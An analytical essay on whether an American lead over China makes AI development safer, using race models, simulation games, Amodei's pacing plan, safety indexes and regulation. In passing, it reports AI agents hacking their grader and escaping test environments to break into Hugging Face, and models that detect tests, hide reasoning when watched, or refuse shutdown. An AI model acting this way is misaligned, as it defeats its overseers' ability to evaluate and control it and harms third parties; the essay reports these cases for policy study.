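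These men want to lead, but DeepSeek's interest in AGI may be fairly recent. A person familiar with the company told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in 2022. Liang had been looking for an important project and had also considered nuclear fusion and air taxis. An AI leader quoted in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* said Chinese researchers are good at getting the most from a few chips but lack the "risk-taking spirit" to invent the next approach.

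China therefore has companies that want to reach AGI first, but its government has so far put other goals ahead of helping them. The government could change its priorities much faster than it could build a chip industry. Clear signs of such a change would be an order to pool the companies' chips for one project, as happens in *AI 2027*, or a ban on publishing the weights of their best models.

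## Whether a larger lead makes the leader more careful

Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a long lead could use part of it to work on safety. Most measurements put the US lead at only three to seven months, or somewhat more if its companies' unreleased models count. Whether an American leader would use any of that time for safety depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Researchers have used mathematical models to study this choice since at least 2013.

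The models discussed here describe generic players who want to win a race, so nationality matters only if it changes the gap between the players, their hostility to each other, or what each would gain or lose.

### What the race models predict

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

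A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner's AI works, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its hostility to the winner. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning in this way is worth about s − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if:

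s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake. Its safety level is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster for a small and a large gap. A gap of 1 would let the leader take every precaution and still draw level with a rival that took none.

| Capability gap | Hostility 0.25 | Hostility 0.5 | Hostility 1 |
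|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

A larger lead makes the leader more careful in this model, as Aschenbrenner expects. But halving the hostility has the same effect on safety as doubling the gap, so a government that widens its lead in a way that angers its rival may gain no safety. For example, if chip controls raised the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 and hostility from 0.4 to 0.6, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.5.

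The result also holds only if the leader knows how far ahead it is. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the leader takes the same precautions as everyone else. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless found this to be the safest case. With two teams, maximum hostility and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, a 33 per cent chance if each knows only its own, and a 42 per cent chance if each knows both. Teams that know they are in a close race take fewer precautions, which outweighs the extra caution of teams that know they are far ahead. Developers get this kind of knowledge from public estimates of the American lead.

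The gap in the formula is between the first and second teams, wherever they are. If the two best developers are both American and a few weeks apart, a six-month lead over China does not make the leader more careful. More competitors can also make developers less careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed.

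Armstrong and colleagues model a single choice, but real governments can wait and learn. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that repeatedly decide whether to deploy a risky technology. Each state gradually learns more about the technology, and the highest of three levels of knowledge makes it completely safe. Before reaching that level, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Deploying a stronger version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of an accident from which its rival would suffer too.

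In this model, the effect of a lead depends on the state that is behind. If that state is only moderately hostile, or has little chance of winning with its current technology, it waits, so a lead is safer than a tie. If it is very hostile and its technology works fairly well, it gambles on deploying early. In that case, catching up reduces the danger, because the state can get the same performance more safely. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up and those level with the leader run fairly, but those slightly behind may cheat as their only chance of winning. The leader may also take more risk, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

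This result assumes that a state that is behind can still win outright. That is plausible for a new weapon, since a crude version might be enough. It is less plausible for superintelligence if building it takes computing power the weaker state lacks. China's models are only a few months behind, but its government's choices about foreign chips do not suggest that it is desperate to reach AGI first.

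Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about two evenly matched players who are already racing. The first to deploy AGI pays a cost of I. With probability π the AGI is safe and brings the winner a benefit of V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. If the loser gets no share of the benefit, the expected payoffs are:

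Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Waiting while the rival deploys: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose that π is 0.8, I is 1 and D is 100. Each player will deploy once V exceeds 1.25, although deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds 26.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the upper limit rises to 251.25 while the lower one stays at 1.25, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the region without deterring anyone.

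The cancellation depends on an equally careless rival deploying if one player waits. If the leader knew that its rival needed another year, waiting would lower the risk. In Tan's model the chance of safe AGI is π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is research time and λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 1 per year, the chance of catastrophe is 37 per cent after one year and 14 per cent after two. Tan's result is therefore a strong argument against a close race but a weak one against relying on a long lead.

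Beliefs about nationality could affect a player's decision to deploy through what Tan calls the "saviour premium". A player who thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. If D is 100 and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, the premium is 20. With a deployment cost of 1, the player would deploy an AGI with no economic value just to stop its rival from going first. An American developer that believes Chinese developers are careless could reason this way, and greater fear of catastrophe would make it hurry more.

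Tan names Amodei among the executives who justify competing on such grounds. Amodei rejects that description of his strategy. He wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means setting an example that other companies follow, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

A careful leader may also encourage its rival to race. Roussel and colleagues describe an outcome called "Subversion", in which the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway. The follower is less afraid and keeps going because it sees a small chance to overtake. The lead has made the leader careful, but the world is still not safe because the follower's system could cause the same catastrophe.

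### How people behave in simulated races

People may not calculate as the players in these models do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simple race in pairs. In each round, choosing "Safe" moved a player forward one step, while choosing "Unsafe" moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

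The data did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, players chose Unsafe less often when they were ahead and more often when they were behind.

This is weak evidence that a lead makes people careful. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the effect of being further ahead was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Players more consistently chose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so. On average, winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, so some players may have gained their lead by taking risks. In the game, the setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, but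 a failure of advanced AI could harm everyone.

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game that more closely resembles the contest between the United States and China. Players represent the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI that would transform society. They compete for researchers, computing power and data, and can make agreements, spy on one another or use military force. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, lasting almost 200 hours in total, played between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent specialist led the three senior facilitators through a structured discussion of what they had observed.

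The companies generally raced. They emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Cooperation usually came only when a government imposed it, through nationalisation or a partnership with companies. Deception was common even when players had agreed to slow down and work on safety. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate.

The games offer little evidence of what a leader would do with a long lead, because teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. Theft of models or research secrets was also among the most common events. Races often split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Katzke and Futerman fear that a rival might attack rather than lose, and players often did this.

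The facilitators also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement guaranteed the independence of Western countries. They found China generally more consistent than the United States in its efforts to reduce risk, because American elections disrupted long-term plans.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report how often things happened in words such as "often" and "generally", and even exact counts would not give real-world probabilities. The designers wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks and built the game around a race, so some of the racing comes from the rules. The 43 games also shared rules and facilitators, which makes them much weaker evidence than 43 independent events. The players did not answer to voters or investors, and starting a war in the game caused no real deaths. The games are more useful for discovering moves that planners have overlooked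 than for estimating how likely those moves are.

### Amodei's plan to slow down within the lead

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up, which he called "pacing the frontier". One reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

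In 2023 he saw little sense in a slowdown because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these faults directly. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, a month of delay now improves safety more than it would have in 2023.

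Amodei's plan has three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check how the company trains its models and how the finished models behave, and they report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors.

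In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. A company only a few weeks ahead of an American competitor cannot safely slow down for months on its own, but a group of American companies months ahead of China might be able to. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that Amodei wants an exemption from competition law, which makes such agreements difficult. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says companies should begin voluntarily, because laws can take a long time to pass.

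The American lead limits how far this second step can go. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that if American companies gave up more than their lead, Chinese projects could move ahead and create a major national security risk. He would therefore also tighten chip controls and security against theft, and he expects these measures to widen the lead over the next three to five years.

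The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei describes several levels, starting with a ban on particular uses, such as using AI to develop biological weapons. Higher levels include testing models for severe risks, a global standards body and limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and the highest is a full pause. He thinks an agreement would need either strong verification or terms narrow enough that cheating could not give one side a decisive military advantage.

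The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It compares his plan to Roussel and colleagues' "Subversion", in which the follower keeps racing, and argues that greater fear of catastrophe, not a shortage of chips, would stop the follower. The two aims are compatible if chip controls slow Chinese developers at least as much as the agreement slows American ones. But Amodei fears a dangerous swarm within 6 to 12 months and expects the controls to widen the lead over three to five years, so an immediate slowdown would have to draw mostly on the existing lead.

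Amodei's November sequel set out five elements for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He still considered a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first.

Amodei also says that leading could improve safety by giving a company more influence over others, which may copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set an example from second place, and thinks the American lead leaves more room to slow down than Amodei thinks it does. Mowshowitz also reports that the companies have given evaluators some access, but less than they promised, partly to protect commercial secrets.

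Some precautions barely reduce the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists rules that would require large companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether models can help with mass-casualty attacks. It calls these "relatively cheap asks". A company could do all of this in a close race, so if it didn't, it would be hard to blame competition with China. A large lead matters much more for precautions that cause long delays, such as stopping a training run for months.

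### What an American slowdown would do to Chinese AI

If following American companies helps Chinese ones, a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. In December 2026, ChinaTalk published an analysis of how large this effect might be. It calls the benefit of following "drafting", a cycling term for saving energy by riding close behind the leader. The term covers distillation and every other benefit, such as adopting methods that American companies have already shown to work.

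The analysis covers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the United States limits what companies put into development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research. In the second, companies keep building at the same speed but spend longer testing each model before releasing it.

#### Limits on inputs

ChinaTalk expects input limits to use up part of the American lead, but probably not all. Each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect.

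The Institute for Progress's figures are about 3.25 months of lead per doubling of computing power and 6.5 months recovered through distillation, which gives a rough idea of how much lead is at stake.

| American computing power | Advantage over China | Lead without distillation | Lead with distillation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Cut by half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months |
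| Cut by three-quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | None |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, because distillation should help less as the gap closes and there is less to copy. On the other hand, the calculation shows only where the lead would settle if computing power were the only limit. A ban on using AI to automate research might shrink American companies' lead much more.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this fading benefit. In its main example, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. Gan took both numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project rather than estimating them, and the model fits them only if the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader.

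The example is more useful for showing how heavily a paused leader's safety margin depends on its rival's computing power. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Computing power also keeps growing during a pause, so if both countries paused for two years and the follower then secretly resumed, it would need only 5.7 months to reach the leader's level, even though the gap in capability had not changed.

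Gan also finds that some one-sided limits lower the leader's own risk but raise the world's. A monthly ceiling on risk does this because it slows the leader most when AI is already very capable, so the follower can catch up at the most dangerous stage. Spreading the delay more evenly avoids much of this problem. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. If both learned equally fast, the follower's catching up would be less dangerous. Amodei wants to slow down now because current models are so useful for safety research, but on Gan's assumptions a late slowdown by one country could be the riskiest kind.

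#### Delayed releases

A longer wait before release would not slow the growth of American capabilities, so ChinaTalk does not count it as pacing. With such a wait, the United States might lose very little of its lead. If drafting is worth six months to Chinese developers and American companies delay each release by an extra six, Chinese developers will wait six months longer for new models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same or even widen.

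Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company matches it in November. An extra six months of testing would move the release to October. The Chinese company would then catch up the following May if it depended entirely on the released model, but still in November if it did not depend on it at all. The benefit of a delay is therefore greatest if Chinese progress depends on copying, and disappears if that progress comes from China's own research.

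Chinese developers have produced important efficiency improvements, and some people think these could make up for their shortage of chips. ChinaTalk doubts this. It cites an argument by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that developers with fewer chips have no special advantage in finding better methods, since they can run fewer experiments. American companies can also adopt Chinese improvements.

Other objections are harder to answer. Spies can steal a model before its release, and researchers can pass on ideas in conversation. ChinaTalk also finds that agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself, is the area where Chinese developers have copied most and come closest to American developers. That ability is especially useful for AI research and hacking, so the United States may have less time available than the average gap suggests.

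Delaying a release also leaves the developer free to use the finished model itself. If the main danger is AI that helps to build its successor inside the company, withholding it from customers for six months does not remove that danger. Secrecy also makes agreements between companies on the pace of development harder to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a model in which a longer lag before new capabilities become visible makes it more tempting to break such an agreement, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Delayed releases might therefore protect the American lead over China while making American companies less willing to trust one another. Embedded evaluators could reduce this problem if they could see unreleased models.

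### Whether any leader has slowed down

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes how OpenAI stopped its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI used the time to improve security and run more safety tests. The pause was expensive, and it shows that a company near the front of the race will sometimes stop.

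But Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's safety rules had said since 2025 that the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

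OpenAI's pause of a few weeks used only a small part of the American lead over China, so its main reason for not waiting longer was probably not fear that a Chinese company would overtake it. 80,000 Hours emphasises ordinary competition, in which every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. A larger national lead would not remove that pressure, because the closest rivals are other American companies.

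Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back finished models, but this is weaker evidence of caution because a company can do so for commercial reasons while it continues training. Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators is a real concession, but it provides for inspection and does not by itself slow development. The clearest evidence for Aschenbrenner's argument would be a group of American companies using several months of their lead over China to slow down together, with outsiders confirming it. As of early December 2026, none of these cases comes close to that.

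## Whether safety practice differs between American, European and Chinese developers

Anthropic wants an American lead partly because it believes Chinese developers take fewer precautions. The most careful American companies publish more about safety than any Chinese company, and their models refuse more dangerous requests. But some American developers do badly on the same measures, and a French company scored lowest in a detailed recent comparison.

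Some precautions are required by law, but a company can drop a voluntary one as soon as a competitor gets close. Its past good practice is therefore a weaker guide to how it will behave in a race than an enforced law is.

### Grades for nine companies

The summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine leading developers. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from company documents, test results, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), though not every expert graded every area. The experts decided for themselves how to weight the 37 indicators. Each company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas.

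| Company | Home country | Overall score |
|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | UK, with an American parent | 2.01 |
| Meta | US | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 |
| xAI | US | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 |

If Google DeepMind counts as American, the five American companies have an average score of 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of about one point. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is twice as large. Country accounts for about 43 per cent of the variance among these eight scores, and the rest is between companies from the same country. The national gap comes mainly from the three highest-scoring American companies, since the other two, Meta and xAI, average 0.99, a quarter of a point more than the Chinese companies.

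The grades for each area help explain the gap. The next table converts the letter grades to points and averages them. The averages are approximate because each letter covers a range of scores.

| Area | American average | Chinese average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 |
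| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The two countries are almost level on current harms, which covers models' safety test results, the protection of users' data, military work and reported harm from products. The other areas depend more on what a company publishes about its plans, tests and internal rules. The Future of Life Institute admits that it is hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that keeps its practices private, so much of the national gap could reflect differences in disclosure.

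The near tie on current harms may make the Chinese companies look safer than they are. The experts marked American companies down for lawsuits over suicides linked to chatbots, a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, and sexualised images that people made with xAI's Grok. An American family can sue an AI company and newspapers will report the case, but the experts might never hear about similar harm in China.

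Some of the information-sharing indicators suit Western companies better. Companies get credit for reporting to a process run by the G7, which China does not belong to, and for signing the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Another indicator gives credit for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, but an endorsement is a measure of agreement with a policy more than of safety practice. The institute tried to make the comparison fairer by giving the experts a summary of Chinese regulation. One of the seven experts, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing.

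Even the leaders scored no higher than D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model helps people cause serious harm, and almost none had obtained an independent review of its safety tests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier promises to pause if their models become too dangerous, and some of them now make their precautions depend on what competitors do. A close Chinese rival could therefore make American companies less careful even if Chinese practice stayed the same.

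A company's record can also change quickly. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited xAI with a formal safety framework that had numerical thresholds, but found the framework narrow. Six months later, xAI's overall grade had fallen from D to F. Grades for OpenAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek also fell, and only Meta's improved.

### What Chinese developers publish

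Anthropic supports its claim about Chinese practice with a 2025 count in which only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. None had published tests of whether a model would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A larger count from autumn 2026 also found little disclosure. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. The firm found published safety results for 31, only nine of which had results by launch day. The companies may have run other tests privately.

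These percentages give a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model, and SemiAnalysis gave no American figure for comparison. Its more useful finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models.

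Some of the most detailed Chinese work on frontier risks comes from outside the main commercial developers. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab worked with Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, on a framework for monitoring and managing those risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the laboratory also published results from its own risk tests, which built on methods used in other countries. But none of the Chinese companies that had signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul AI summit had fulfilled them, and compliance elsewhere was also inconsistent.

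Chinese commercial developers have started to do more on safety. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and new limits on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much these measures achieve until the companies publish more test results.

American and Chinese companies also differ in what they disclose about accidents. American companies have publicly reported AI agents that escaped from test environments, although no federal law guarantees such disclosure. For *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville looked for similar cases in Chinese developers' technical papers. The papers describe agents that exploited network access they already had or crashed internal systems, but none that broke out of a properly secured environment or caused an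 incident in another organisation's systems.

Chinese agents may never have done this outside a test. But Chinese law requires companies to report serious incidents only to the authorities, so the public might not hear of one. Z.ai's handling of software flaws also shows how the state can limit disclosure. The company used to publish a list of flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and said these flaws were already public. It has since removed the list and says it will publish future findings through state databases.

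Chinese models are capable of similar behaviour. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment in August 2026.

### How the models respond to dangerous requests

Outside testers can examine a finished model even if its developer publishes nothing about safety. In 2025 NIST, the American standards agency that CAISI belongs to, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. American comparison models complied with 8 per cent. In simulated tasks, agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that conflicted with what the user wanted.

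Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but the test did not treat all the models alike. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran downloaded weights instead of using the developers' services, so any filters DeepSeek adds to its own service could not have helped. Three of the four American models, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4, have no public weights, so CAISI must have reached them in another way, and their makers' filters may have been active.

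The fourth American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is open-weight. TechRepublic reports that the American models complied with 5 to 12 per cent of harmful requests. If gpt-oss was among them, a developer can publish a model's weights and still train it to refuse most such requests. But someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove that training, whichever country the model comes from.

CAISI works for a government that competes with China, so evidence from other sources is useful. Concordia AI, based in Beijing and Singapore, found a similar advantage for two American companies in a 2025 comparison of models from 15 developers. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that only Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models consistently scored above 80 for the strength of their safeguards. Google's models, which were also compared, did not, so the leading companies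 stood out more clearly than the United States as a whole.

Several tests from 2026 cover newer Chinese models. An independent assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published in April and cited by Anthropic, found that the model failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did.

CAISI's results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model helped testers develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but it seemed harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. The 94 per cent figure for R1-0528 is therefore not representative of all Chinese models.

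In a later test by British and American government agencies, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. This result cannot show whether American models have better safeguards. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the agencies were comparing capabilities, so they tested the American models with some safeguards turned off.

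A model that refuses more requests is not always safer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Standard reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the intrusion because more restricted American models were less useful. Defenders often need to ask the same questions as attackers, so safeguards that block those questions can leave defenders worse off.

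Researchers built most safety tests around models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and few independent groups regularly test Chinese models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that some Chinese models detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. OpenAI's Astra detected tests about half the time, so published results may make both American and Chinese models look safer than they are.

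### Concern, money and outside scrutiny

If Chinese developers are less careful, the available survey evidence suggests that this is not because Chinese researchers worry less about AI. In a 2024 survey of AI researchers, those educated in Asia gave a median extinction risk of 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those from North America and Europe. Asia is much larger than China, and researchers do not always set company policy, so this is only indirect evidence about Chinese developers.

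Official Chinese forums have also discussed extreme risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report for the World Internet Conference, which China's main AI regulator organises. The report, led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, warns that advanced AI could threaten "even human survival".

ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* argues that money is a bigger obstacle to AI safety work in China than ideology. Independent safety research there has almost no funding, and people who care about AI risk have few full-time jobs to apply for. Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, and one or two could finance many such jobs. But under the 2016 Charity Law, charities must accept government supervision, and the state wants them to help deliver services it approves of. As a result, the government has to lead safety work.

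People in San Francisco or Washington can earn a good living working on AI risk, but outside checks on American developers are still weak. The Future of Life Institute's experts judged Anthropic's safety framework the most detailed of those they graded. But they noted that the company had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint" in its risk assessment, and one called its plan for reducing the risk of losing control of AI "sensible but entirely inadequate".

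These criticisms show that even Anthropic, which has the highest score in the safety index, is far from proving that a more capable model would be safe. The institute's survey let companies fill gaps in their public disclosures. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, while xAI, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not. None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, so outside reviewers have much less to examine.

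China has public bodies that test models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a state-backed research institute, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 with help from an industry alliance. China's self-described counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes dates from February 2025. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, it is a network of universities, AI laboratories and think tanks, so some members belong to the industry that a safety institute would examine.

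### What the law requires before release

The EU, the United States and China all regulate AI developers to some extent, but their rules cover different dangers.

| | Main duties before release | Who checks | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them and reduce serious risks | European Commission | Limits on access to the EU market; fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
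| US | No general federal duty to publish; California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | State attorney general in California | Up to $1 million for each violation in California |
| China | Security assessment and registration for public AI services that could influence opinion; labels on AI-made content | Cyberspace regulator | Orders to correct or suspend a service |

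#### European Union

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its grades two months earlier, so Mistral's failing grade does not show how a European company behaves when the Commission can punish it.

The EU's AI Act applies to developers that offer models in the EU, wherever their headquarters are, so Anthropic and OpenAI have the same duties there as Mistral. European law could improve American practice even if no European company reached the frontier. It has less influence over a developer that can afford to stay out of the European market.

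#### United States

California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow their own frameworks, but it does not set a level of risk at which they must stop. New York and Illinois have also passed AI safety laws. The Future of Life Institute observed companies publishing fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, although the frameworks still lacked measurable limits and clear authority to stop a release. This is some evidence that legal duties change what companies publish, and weaker evidence that they change how companies build models.

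The federal government can act much more forcefully, but does so case by case. Its June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic came within days of Claude Fable 5's release, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. Export controls can halt access to a model on national security grounds, but they do not specify which safety tests a developer must run beforehand.

#### China

China requires more official approval before a company can offer a chatbot to the public. Since September 2025, developers have also had to follow a standard for labelling AI-made content, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026). Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that an April 2026 rule requires companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees to review AI projects in advance.

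China's binding rules deal mainly with how AI services affect users and society. According to The Indian Express, they do not generally require developers to assess a model based on its capabilities or to publish the assessment. A company could therefore satisfy the regulator about political content and fraud without showing that its model would not help someone make a biological weapon. China's revised Cybersecurity Law includes an article on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the article as a signal of government priorities that creates no new binding duties for developers.

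Chinese officials take the more extreme dangers of AI seriously in their guidance. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, makes human control of AI one of its main principles. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their actions from testers or broke into outside systems to improve their test scores. It also warns that AI may improve itself faster than people can predict or control.

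The guidance on open-weight models has become more specific. The 2025 version warned that open models could help criminals, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) found its proposed response unsatisfying. The new version points out that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders struggle to check how the models' safeguards work.

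China may soon turn part of this guidance into law. The Standard reports that a government policy from May 2026 requires developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour by AI agents, and that officials are drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. If China adopts and enforces it, Chinese developers could have stricter legal duties on agents than American developers, even while publishing less about their tests.

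Neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government seems eager to pass many new AI laws. At a G20 meeting, both signed principles that discourage AI-specific legislation, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China stand on AI safety*.

### Country, company and open release

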